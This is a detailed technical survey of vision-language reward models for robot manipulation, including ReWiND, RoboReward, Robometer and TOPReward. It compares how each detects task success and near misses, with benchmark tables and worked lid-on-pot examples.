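| ReWiND without reworded instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ReWiND with every frame's position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| ReWiND without Meta-World demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 |

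Removing rewinding hurt the ranking of attempts more than the ranking of frames, as one would expect if rewinding mainly teaches the model about failure. Marking every frame's position improved the ranking of frames but worsened the ranking of attempts, so in this case a higher value-order correlation came with a worse reward.

The comparison puts VLC at a disadvantage, because VLC is designed to learn from failed attempts but here had only the successful demonstrations. It still shows that VLC's ranking loss is a poor substitute for training on failures.

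With three groups, the correlation is 1 if the order is right and 0.5 if one neighbouring pair is swapped. An average of 0.82 would result from eleven tasks in the right order and six with one swap. We can't tell from this average whether the swaps were between successes and near-successes, the pair that matters for timing.

### Learning new tasks

A policy first trains on the demonstrations, with rewards from ReWiND, and then practises a new task with only a sentence to describe the goal. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, policies reached 79% success on eight unseen Meta-World tasks after 100,000 steps, about twice VLC's result. Policies that received only a success signal stayed near zero. Zhang and colleagues picked tasks on which the pretrained policy already behaved reasonably, which probably made all the success rates higher than on a random selection of tasks.

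The real-robot experiments used a pair of cheap arms and five tasks, including folding a towel and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box. An hour of practice raised average success from 12% to 68% with ReWiND and from 8% to 10% with VLC. ReWiND did not help when the initial policy confidently performed the wrong task, because that behaviour took too long to unlearn.

A person watched the real robot and signalled each success, which added a bonus to the reward and ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues considered detecting success automatically with a threshold on ReWiND's score, but the range of scores varied too much between unseen tasks.

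ReWiND's success bonus, which was 200 in Meta-World and given only once, does not remove the incentive to hover. Suppose 100 steps remain, a hovering lid scores 0.9 per step and a dropped one 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the Meta-World pretraining. Lowering the lid then has a higher expected return than hovering only if it works more than about 21% of the time. With VLC's bonus, which the robot received at every step after success, the threshold was about 1%.

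### Adapt2Reward's recorded failures

In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a video-language model on recordings of robots failing, which take more work to produce than rewound videos. They point out that collections of human videos contain few failures, so a model that can tell closing a drawer from opening one may still miss a drawer left ajar.

The obvious method is to train a classifier on successes labelled 1 and failures labelled 0. With few robot videos to train on, Yang and colleagues expected the classifier to reward whatever resembled the training successes, and it did give high rewards to failed attempts on an unseen task.

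Adapt2Reward sorts failures by type instead. After each pass through the training data, a clustering algorithm divides a task's failed videos into three groups according to their embeddings. Each group has a failure prompt, a few learned embeddings placed in front of those of the instruction, a bit like adding "failed in the second way". Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the embedding of a failed video from group $k^*$, $\mathbf{u}$ that of the plain instruction, and $\mathbf{u}_k$ that of the instruction with failure prompt $k$. In the usual form of a contrastive loss, the objective is

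$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_{k^*}/\tau}}{e^{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_k/\tau}}$$

This pulls the failed video towards its own group's prompt and away from the plain instruction. For a successful video, the failure prompts serve as extra wrong answers.

In one group of attempts to close a drawer, the robot arm wandered without touching the drawer. In another, the robot closed the drawer and then opened it again, which rewinding could imitate. In the last, the robot lined up with the drawer but did not finish closing it.

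Yang and colleagues tested the model on four simulated tasks for which it had seen no robot videos, using a planner that chose actions by their predicted scores. With human videos of six other tasks in the training data, the robot succeeded in 69% of attempts, against 39% for LIV trained on the same successes. Without human videos, the rates were 30% and 28%. Training on failures seems to have helped on new tasks mainly when the model also had varied human actions to learn from, although Adapt2Reward and LIV differ in other ways too. Combining failures from random movements with near-successes worked better than using either alone.

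In a second simulator, training used 500 successes and 500 failures for each of 12 tasks. Simulators can label attempts automatically, but on a real robot, the 6,000 failures alone would take 100 hours at a minute per attempt, and someone would also have to reset the scene and judge the results. ReWiND needs a handful of successes per task and no failures, but its training covers only the kinds of failure that a reversed video of a success can resemble.

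### What a reversed success leaves out

Every image in a rewound video comes from a successful attempt. Rewinding works for showing a robot that backs away from the pot or takes the lid off again, since the robot passes through much the same positions in reverse. It only roughly imitates a dropped lid, because a reversed lift sets the lid down gently where it came from, while a dropped lid falls quickly and may end up on the floor.

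No rewound video shows a lid that has landed slightly off the rim. The most similar image is frame 10, which has a target of 1.0, and nothing in ReWiND's objective trains the model to tell the two apart. Mismatched instructions don't help either, because they pair the sentence with a video of a different task.

Another group's experiments support both sides of this assessment. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for folding T-shirts and had it sort 36 real-robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It got 35 right when trained with rewinding and 30 without, because the version without rewinding scored failures too highly. On a dish-unloading task, it got 30 right with rewinding and 27 without. But ReWiND itself, which they trained for comparison, correctly classified only seven of the 12 failures on each task. It gave a high score to one "fake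 finish", in which the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and then put it in the corner where finished shirts go.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared ReWiND and two other reward models with human judgements of real-robot attempts. The models picked the better of two attempts 72–77% of the time for pick-and-place tasks, but only 52–62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. ReWiND's score kept rising as a robot spilled nuts beside a plate. Tian and colleagues argue that altered videos of successes cannot represent the failures that arise when a policy responds to its own mistakes. They also gave a general vision-language model examples of failure to consult. Written descriptions made little difference, but adding videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks.

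That test probably understates what ReWiND can do, because it used a version trained only on Open X-Embodiment. When Zhang and colleagues left out demonstrations from the test environment, ReWiND's score for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. Training on real failures is not enough by itself either. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network with recorded failures, and its rankings in unfamiliar scenes were no better than chance. A large pretrained vision-language model did much better when trained with the same objectives.

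Simulators can produce physical failures without a person staging them. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planned successful attempts in a simulator and then disturbed them, for example by shifting the grasp so that the gripper closed on air, or by twisting the arm until the object fell. The simulator supplied a progress label for every step. Their model predicted such labels with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best existing model they tested. Part of this difference arises because only their model had learned these labelling rules.

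*SOLE-R1* (2026) both reverses parts of real videos, where no simulator state is available, and adds random deviations to demonstrations in simulation. The deviations occur throughout the attempt, so some failures come after the robot has done most of the task. These late failures help the model learn to distinguish completed tasks from those that only look complete.

*FailureGen* (2026) starts from real failures and uses a video-generating model to transfer their movements into recordings of successful attempts. In a preliminary comparison, a failure detector trained on real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failures, while one trained only on real videos found 28. Someone still has to record the original failures, but one video of a lid landing off the rim could provide many training examples.

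## RoboReward, Robometer and training on near misses

Training on more failed attempts helps only if the model can pick out the detail that made each one fail, and the enlarged ReWiND network could not do this in unfamiliar scenes. Several groups have therefore started with a generative vision-language model, which takes images or video and a text question and writes an answer, and trained it further to judge robots. RoboReward (January 2026) gives each finished attempt a single score from 1 to 5. Robometer (March 2026) estimates progress and success at every frame.

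### Processing the video together with the instruction

CLIP and S3D embed the images without using the instruction, and VLC combines the caption with only one embedding per frame. A generative model instead divides each frame into patches and puts them in one sequence with the words of the instruction. Its layers can relate words to patches directly, so "on the pot" can affect how the model processes the gap between the lid and the rim.

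RoboReward and Robometer both start from Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba that can answer questions about images and video. *RoboReward* trains versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, keeping the image encoder frozen and adjusting only the layers after it. This may limit what the model can learn about contact. If the encoder produces almost the same features for a hovering lid and a resting one, the later layers have little information to distinguish them.

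### Five points for the final state

Before building its dataset, RoboReward compared three kinds of reward in Robomimic, a simulator for robot manipulation. A vision-language model learned to predict success (yes or no), progress on a continuous scale, or progress on a five-point scale from a video of the whole attempt. The predictions then served as rewards for improving a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Both kinds of progress reward worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal. The learned yes-or-no reward did much worse, although the simulator's signal was also yes or no. One possible reason is that a mistaken yes makes the reward wrong by its full range, while a one-step error on the five-point scale makes it wrong by a quarter of the range.

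The developers chose the five steps because people label more consistently with them than with a continuous scale. The score depends only on the final state. The right-hand column below applies their rubric to the lid example.

| Score | Final state | Lid example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The lid is still where it started |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The lid is slightly closer to the pot |
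| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The gripper holds the lid above the pot |
| 4 | Right place, but one minor requirement unmet | The lid rests on the pot, but the gripper hasn't let go |
| 5 | All requirements met | The lid rests on the pot by itself |

A strict rater might give the hovering lid a 3 and a lenient one a 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, those scores are 0.5 and 0.75, compared with 0.9 for the same frame under ReWiND's targets. Scores of 3 or 4 would therefore leave a large rise in reward, between 0.25 and 0.5, for the end of the task.

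### Making failures out of successes

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, where nearly every attempt succeeds. The rest come from RoboArena, where people at several sites run competing policies on the same type of arm and score each attempt from 0 to 100. RoboArena includes real failures, but only for that type of arm.

To get failures for the other robots, the developers kept a successful video and changed its instruction:

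1. GPT-5 mini describes the video from one frame per second, with particular attention to the final state.
2. It plans four new instructions for which the same video would deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. A small language model writes the instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks them and rejects any set that doesn't fit the video or the rubric.

A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", which deserves a 1, or with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which deserves partial credit. Training on such examples penalizes the model for ignoring the instruction. But the planning prompt rules out instructions about releasing the gripper for scores of 2 to 4, so these examples do little to teach the model to judge whether the robot has let go.

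The developers also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction. A lid video that stops at frame 9, scored lower than the full video, is the kind of near miss a reward model needs in its training data. But the cuts come at fixed fractions of the video, so one falls just before the moment of success only by chance. GPT-5 mini must also detect the gap under the lid to approve the right label, because people checked only the test set.

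The table shows the average error of the 4B model, in points on the five-point scale, after training with and without these examples.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Both kinds of artificial failure helped a lot across the benchmark as a whole, partly because the benchmark contains failures from the same process and the model could learn patterns in how that process labels them. On RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts, the artificial failures made no difference. Training already included 7,337 RoboArena examples, which may have been enough for that robot. The experiment does not show how much artificial failures help with real failures on robots without recorded failures.

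Training on shortened videos can also do harm if there are too few of them. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a success classifier on ten demonstrations for each set of tasks. They used the ends of the demonstrations as successes, and earlier sections or other tasks as failures. When they used the classifier's judgements as rewards, average success fell by 3 points in one set-up and 12 in another. They think the classifier overfitted to how expert demonstrations look.

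### Twenty-two models on one benchmark

RoboReward's benchmark contains 2,831 videos from 14 kinds of robot. Its measure is the mean absolute error between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert\hat r_i-r_i\rvert$$

If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows selected results from January 2026. Newer general models may well do better.

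| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without RoboReward's training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The comparison with the original Qwen3-VL shows that RoboReward's training helps. GPT-5 mini's second place, ahead of the larger GPT-5, is harder to interpret because GPT-5 mini had helped make and check the artificial failures, and the people who verified the test labels could read its reasoning. On RoboArena it came fifth, behind two Qwen models that had no extra training.

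The overall figure gives each of 23 data sources equal weight, so a source with 19 videos counts as much as RoboArena with 1,000. It also hides large differences between sources. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos but 1.20 on a set of household tasks such as making coffee, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 0.17.

For detecting success, the bigger problem is that the measure counts all one-point errors equally. Suppose a model gives a 5 to every attempt that deserves a 4 and makes no other mistakes. If the correct scores are equally common, its error is 0.2, far lower than that of any model in the table, but it can't distinguish the closest near misses from successes.

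### Misjudged endings and two tasks on a real arm

*RoboReward* gives three examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 misjudging an ending. The model gave a 5 to the attempt that ended with the toy monkey held above its towel. It also gave a 5 to an attempt to pull a drawer open, although the gripper dropped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. In the third example, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2.

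The developers then asked the model to describe each video. It described the rooms and objects well, but for the closed drawer it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back. For the open drawer, the description ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp" the handle. The model described the monkey as lying on the towel. These descriptions came from a separate question, so they may not reflect how the model reached its scores, but they contain the same mistakes about the last moments.

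A training experiment with a real WidowX arm also used both tasks. The policy first learned from demonstrations, then practised each task for 6,000 steps, with one reward at the end of each attempt. Neither reward model had further training for these tasks. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 5% | 10% |
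| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the drawer task, the person and RoboReward differ by only two attempts out of 20. The two models differ by eight attempts on the monkey task, which is harder to attribute to chance. That difference also fits the example of the hovering monkey, since a policy that gets the top score for holding the toy above the towel earns nothing more by putting it down. The developers do not report how often this scoring error occurred during training.

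### One score for the whole attempt

A correct score of 5 means the task's condition holds when the video ends. It doesn't show whether the lid came to rest in the last frame or long before it. If the robot puts the lid on and then knocks it off, the attempt contains a moment of success but should get a low score.

RoboReward can produce an estimate of the moment if a program runs it repeatedly on the video so far and stops at the first 5. Repeated checks create more chances for a false positive, though. Suppose the model wrongly gives a 5 on 2% of checks, and the program checks 30 times during a failed attempt. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

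$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 0.45$$

Errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower. Still, a model that judges finished videos well may be a poor signal for when to stop.

### Robometer's three outputs

Robometer estimates success during the attempt. Liang and colleagues trained it on about 1.06 million videos with instructions, mostly of robots. It takes eight frames from the attempt so far, always including the first and the current one. An extra marker follows each frame, and two small networks use the model's internal state at that marker to estimate progress from 0 to 1 and the probability of success. That state depends only on the instruction and the frames up to that point.

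In training, the model receives two videos for the same instruction, and a third output predicts which one carries it out better. The full objective adds up the losses for the three outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

If the third output is $x$, the predicted probability that the first video is better is $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is $-\log\sigma(x)$ if the first video is better and $-\log(1-\sigma(x))$ if the second is. With $x=2$, the probability is 88%, and the loss is 0.13 if the prediction is right and 2.13 if it is wrong.

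Comparisons make failed attempts usable without anyone having to decide how much progress each one made, because knowing that another attempt went better is enough. Each pair consists of a better and a worse attempt at the same task, attempts at two different tasks, or a video and a rewound version of it.

The progress target for a successful video is still elapsed time, so the hovering lid at frame 9 has a target of 0.9. Most recorded failures have no progress target and affect the progress score only indirectly, because the outputs share one large network. An exception is RoboReward's training set, which Liang and colleagues added with its scores rescaled from 0 to 1.

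### The frames missing from success training

The success output has a target of 0 before the end of a successful video and 1 at the end. But recordings often continue after the robot has finished, so Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each data source and marked when the task was done. They set each source's cutoff at the point by which nine of the ten were complete, and treated every later frame as a success. Many cutoffs are at 95% of the video's length, and one is at 70%. In most videos, the robot will have succeeded somewhat before the cutoff.

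They also left frames close to completion out of the success loss, because such frames are often ambiguous. If the excluded range begins at a progress of 0.8, frames 8 and 9 of the lid video have no success label. The loss teaches the model that frame 7 is not a success and frame 10 is, but not where between them its prediction should change. Leaving out unreliable labels is sensible, but it also removes the frames that would teach the model to distinguish a hovering lid from a resting one, so the model has to learn this mainly from comparisons with failed attempts.

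### What comparisons and failures added

Liang and colleagues tested versions of Robometer on unseen tasks in the LIBERO simulator and on several hundred new recordings from three universities. The rank correlation below is the share of pairs of attempts ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. The gap is the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures.

| Training | LIBERO: rank correlation | LIBERO: gap | New recordings: rank correlation | New recordings: gap |
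|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without comparisons | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, successful videos only | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped even when all the original videos were successes, and real failures helped further. If there are no ties, a rank correlation of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order. The gap of 0.32 is an average over all failures. Near misses presumably score higher than attempts in which little happened, so the gap just before success is probably smaller.

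On the new recordings, RoboReward's 4B and 8B models reached rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so more of its lead seems to come from its larger dataset than from its training method. This measure also puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, because its five-point scale produces many ties, which receive no credit.

In choosing which of two videos matched an instruction, Robometer was right 97.6% of the time when the videos showed different tasks, but 82.5% of the time when they showed better and worse attempts at the same task. GPT-5 mini, which received only the last frame of each video, scored 65.1% and 55.5%, respectively.

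Processing the two videos together gave a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.33 with a more common method, which scores each video separately and trains the difference between the scores to predict the preference. Liang and colleagues suggest that joint processing lets the model compare details of the two videos directly, while separate scores have to be consistent across the whole dataset.

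### Ending an episode at 0.6

In the online experiments, a robot arm practiced taking a bowl out of a tall dish rack and putting it on a cluttered table. An episode ended as a success when Robometer's success probability exceeded 0.6, or as a failure after 240 steps. A person only had to reset the scene. For comparison, Liang and colleagues ran the same training with RoboReward 4B and treated a score of 5 as success.

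| | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected successes during practice | 6 | 18 |
| False successes during practice | 45 | 0 |
| Success on the bowl task (20% before practice) | 55% | 85% |
| Success on a two-stage task (20% before practice) | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the robot had moved the wrong object. The policy still improved on the bowl task, although 88% of the successes RoboReward reported were false. The counts come from two separate training runs, so Robometer's 18 correct detections partly reflect a better policy. With only 18 detections, the true error rate could also be as high as about 15%, even though none of them were wrong.

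In the two-stage task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often gave these attempts a 5, and the system moved on to the lid. After training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Robometer rarely accepted these near misses.

The reward for the bowl task was the progress score minus 1 at every step until success, when the subtraction stopped and the episode ended. Hovering with a score of 0.9 therefore brings a penalty of 0.1 per step, so the robot has no incentive to delay success to collect more rewards. An overrated near miss can still discourage the robot from finishing. If the lid example had 100 steps left and a dropped lid scored 0.3 for the rest of the attempt, lowering the lid would be worthwhile only if it worked more than about 85% of the time. The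 robot also has an incentive to trigger a false success, because that ends the penalties.

Robometer did less well in a test of failure detection with 100 attempts at seven tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it detected 77% of the failures and correctly accepted 70% of the successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward 4B. For folding a towel, Robometer's figures were 54% and 56%, close to chance. The clean result with the bowl therefore probably depends a good deal on the task.

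Policies that learned from a fixed mixture of expert and clumsy recordings also did better with Robometer's rewards, succeeding on average 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative. When Robometer's scores were used to choose which recordings a policy should imitate, it succeeded 4.5 times as often.

### Uneven results across LIBERO

Wang and colleagues used Robometer in a different system. Their policies practised inside a world model that generates video of each action's outcome, and a reward model judged the videos. The table shows success in the real simulator on four suites of ten tasks, with a world model that had seen one demonstration of each task. The last column uses the original Qwen3-VL as the judge, without training on robots.

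| LIBERO suite | Before practice | Robometer | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (new arrangements) | 54.6% | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| Object (new objects) | 46.4% | 64.8% | 56.4% |
| Goal (new goals) | 52.2% | 53.2% | 58.2% |
| Long (longer tasks) | 20.2% | 21.8% | 30.8% |

Robometer's rewards raised success by 18 points on two suites and by less than two points on the others. These figures measure policies, so they also depend on how realistic the generated videos were. But with the same world model, Qwen3-VL's rewards raised success on the long tasks by more than ten points, so poor video can't fully explain Robometer's small gains. Task unfamiliarity doesn't explain them well either, because Robometer's training data included these suites. Wang and colleagues had treated Robometer as a reference for what a well-informed judge could achieve.

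Eight frames may be too few for the long tasks, where attempts last 472 steps on average. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can miss key events in very long tasks because of how it samples frames.

### How much the wording matters

Short instructions may be another problem. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot made coffee by inserting a pod, closing the machine and placing the cup. Robometer's progress score rose throughout when the instruction described the steps in detail, but with a brief instruction it stalled and sometimes fell, although the attempt was going well. This is a single example, but two people who want the same thing could give the robot quite different rewards because they word the instruction differently.

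Training on the changed instructions in *RoboReward* teaches the model to lower its score when the meaning changes, but the coffee example requires a score that stays the same when only the wording changes. RoboReward's developers also used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar of their instructions, so their benchmark does not measure how well the models handle carelessly typed ones. ReWiND's reworded instructions are closer to what the coffee example requires. A direct test would score one video against many paraphrases and measure how much the score changes, especially between a near miss and a success.

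### The case for recording real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need far more recordings of real failures. Such recordings are scarce, partly because causing failures on purpose can damage equipment. Even in Robometer's dataset of a million videos, only about 140,000 come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three quarters of those come from simulators.

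In one of their examples, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested gave high scores. A model that judges only the final state, as RoboReward does, could also miss the collision if the lid ended up in the right place.

In Tian and colleagues' own experiment with a general vision-language model, videos of failures helped mainly with simple tasks. The largest gains on difficult tasks came from adding a score for every frame of a failed attempt to the examples in the model's prompt. To get these scores, they had the model produce ten sets for each pair of attempts and kept one that ranked the attempts as a person had. Accuracy rose by about 10%, even for pouring and using tools. However, the examples of failure came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment does not show that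 failures on one task help with another.

Robometer's tests give better evidence on that point, since adding recorded failures improved its rankings on unfamiliar robots. Artificial failures were still useful. Removing the pairs that included a recorded worse attempt lowered the rank correlation on new recordings from 0.64 to 0.59, while removing rewound videos lowered it to 0.48. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues briefly trained the original Qwen3-VL on a dataset with 9,440 failures and 1,282 successes. Its rank correlation reached only about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 when the same training started from Robometer.

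Tian and colleagues consider the objection that cameras miss important information, such as contact forces. They reply that people can judge the same videos without it. This reply is convincing for spilled nuts or a toppled bowl, but less so for a loose grip or a lid that barely touches the rim, where a person watching the video might also be unsure.

They also ask laboratories to stop discarding failures from ordinary work. The 45 attempts that RoboReward wrongly accepted at the cluttered table would be a good place to start, because with corrected labels they would train the model on mistakes it had actually rewarded.

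## Asking a general model whether the task is done

RoboReward and Robometer learned to judge robots from large collections of scored attempts. A generative vision-language model can also judge an attempt without such training if asked, for example, whether the lid is on the pot. The answer is about whether the task's condition is met, so a yes could mark the moment of success, but in practice it often comes too early.

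### Yes-or-no questions about short clips

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, called this approach SuccessVQA, after "visual question answering". They used Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The model did little better than guessing on attempts in a simulated house, so they fine-tuned its visual layers on labelled clips.

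People labeled each attempt by marking the first frame of success. A program then cut the recording into eight-frame clips of about seven seconds each and paired every clip with a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" The correct answer was yes if the task was complete at the end of the clip. The clips did not overlap, so even a perfect model would place the moment of success only to within about seven seconds. In the lid example, training would include a clip that ends with the lid hovering only if the program happened to cut the recording at that moment.

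On a real robot arm, Flamingo correctly judged 94–96% of attempts to insert a gear and 82–87% of attempts to remove one. Image classifiers built for these tasks reached 97–99%. When Du and colleagues switched to another camera, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 48 percentage points and Flamingo's fell by 4 to 8. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered no for the first clip and yes for the last, so these figures do not depend on when the answer changed.

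A test on Ego4D came closer to measuring timing. The negative clips came from just before an action and often showed its beginning. Flamingo reached 99% accuracy on the training clips but only 62% on new ones. The positive clips contained the frame where an object's state starts to change, not the one where the change is complete, so a model that learned these labels perfectly would still output yes slightly early.

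### Choosing the better of two images

A model may find it easier to compare two images than to judge one. RL-VLM-F, which Wang and colleagues tested against RoboCLIP, takes two random images from the robot's practice and has a general model describe how well each achieves the goal. A second prompt contains that description and requests a label: first image, second image or no difference. The program discards pairs with no difference and trains a small reward network $r$ on the rest with a preference loss like Robometer's, in which

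$$P(\text{image 2 is better})=\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward network's scores for the two images. The network then scores every step of practice, so the large model only has to label the pairs.

Wang and colleagues tried seven simulated tasks, using GPT-4V for folding a cloth and Gemini Pro for the other six. On all seven, policies did better with these rewards than with CLIP's scores. On six, they did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons from the simulator's reward function. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 1 for each image worked less well. For opening a drawer, the reward learned from such scores stayed at zero throughout a perfect attempt, probably because the model had given nearly every image a zero.

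The comparisons became less accurate as the two images got closer in progress. Frames 9 and 10 of the lid video would therefore often produce a wrong label or none. The researchers also made the robot arm transparent in the Meta-World images to focus the model on the objects. This hides whether the gripper has let go, although a lid in mid-air would still look odd.

### Scoring shuffled frames

Generative Value Learning, or GVL, prompts a model to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video. It shuffles the frames first so that the model can't just give later frames higher percentages. For the lid video, the model might receive frames 7, 2, 10 and 4. It has to judge each one by its content, and the program then puts the percentages back in order. The prompt can also include scored examples from other tasks or from videos of people. Ma and colleagues applied GVL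 to more than 300 real tasks without training a model for any of them.

How well GVL works depends heavily on the model. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) compared GVL's percentages with the true order of frames in 33 robot datasets. The value-order correlation was 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but among open models it was 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and about zero with Molmo2-8B. Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models could follow the video but were bad at expressing progress as a number.

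### Progress from the probability of "True"

TOPReward avoids written numbers. Its prompt contains the video so far and a statement that the robot in it completes the task, followed by a request to decide whether this is true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "True":

$$r_t=\log p_\theta\big(\text{True}\mid o_{1:t},\,l\big)$$

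Here $o_{1:t}$ are the frames up to step $t$, $l$ is the instruction, and $\theta$ stands for the model's unchanged weights. Chen and colleagues draw a progress curve by repeating this for several lengths of the video and rescaling the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

The table shows how this would work for the lid, with invented probabilities.

| Video ends at | Probability of "True" | Logarithm | Rescaled score |
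|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0 |
| Frame 9 (lid hovering) | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.91 |
| Frame 10 (lid resting) | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.00 |

The model's output is uncertain for the hovering lid and nearly certain for the resting one, which is a useful distinction. But the logarithm gives a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 the same weight as one from 0.1 to 1, so most of the curve's height comes from early changes between very small probabilities. Rescaling also gives every attempt, including failures, a maximum of 1, so Chen and colleagues use the rescaled scores only to study progress within an attempt.

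Using the probability of the instruction's own words worked less well, probably because the model gives the word "apple" a high probability whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

The TOPReward paper tests its method on a new benchmark, ManiRewardBench, which has 130 real tasks on four types of robot. It uses 497 successful attempts at 113 of the tasks to test progress estimation, and a separate set of 150 successes and 129 failures to test success detection. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure.

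| Method | Model | Value-order correlation | Success above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.728 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| Robometer | Its own trained model | 0.858 | 0.930 |

TOPReward matched or beat Robometer without any training on robots, which suggests the open models had more information about progress than their written percentages showed. The larger Qwen model was worse at ordering frames but better at separating successes from failures.

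The success test does not measure timing, though. Its score combines the answer to a yes-or-no question about the full video with the rise in the model's average preference for "True" over "False" from the first three video lengths to the last three. If the lid lands just before the end, two of the last three clips may end while it is still in the air.

The method needs access to word probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. It is also sensitive to formatting. When Chen and colleagues put the same prompt in the usual chat format, Qwen3-VL-8B's value-order correlation on three of the robots fell from 0.945 to 0.500. Gemini requires a chat format, which may be why it did worse with TOPReward than with GVL.

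### Success before the object is in place

General models still answer yes too early when they supervise robots. In *MotorMind* (2026), one general model plans a robot's actions and checks their outcome. The paper lists premature claims of completion as one of the system's two main remaining sources of error. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Qwen3-VL-8B often reported success while the robot was still picking up an object. When the task was to put a can in a container, it answered yes for 26.1% of the clips in which the can was not yet in place.

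The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged. It starts from a few successful demonstrations in which a person has labelled each frame as complete or incomplete. Each demonstration yields one clip per frame, running from the start of the video to that frame. The ten-frame lid video would give nine clips labelled 0 (incomplete) and one labelled 1 (complete). The clip that ends at frame 9 is a near miss with a reliable label, the kind of example that Robometer's success training left out.

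The search then repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. A second model receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong.
2. It writes a new instruction $p$.
3. The judge labels all the clips using $p$.
4. The program keeps $p$ if it improves the objective

$$\hat{\mathcal O}(p)=\text{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

TNR is the share of incomplete clips that the judge rejects, and TPR is the share of complete clips that it accepts. The small weight on TPR makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising successes. An instruction that always produced a "no" would score 1.00, only 0.01 below a perfect one. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so the researchers ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

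| Task | False positives, before and after | Successes recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1%, then 0% | 100%, then 68.8% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 1.4%, then 0% | 33.3%, then 6.7% |
| Nut onto peg (Meta-World) | 5.3%, then 0% | 0.6%, then 14.9% |
| Box pulled with a stick | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 41.3% |

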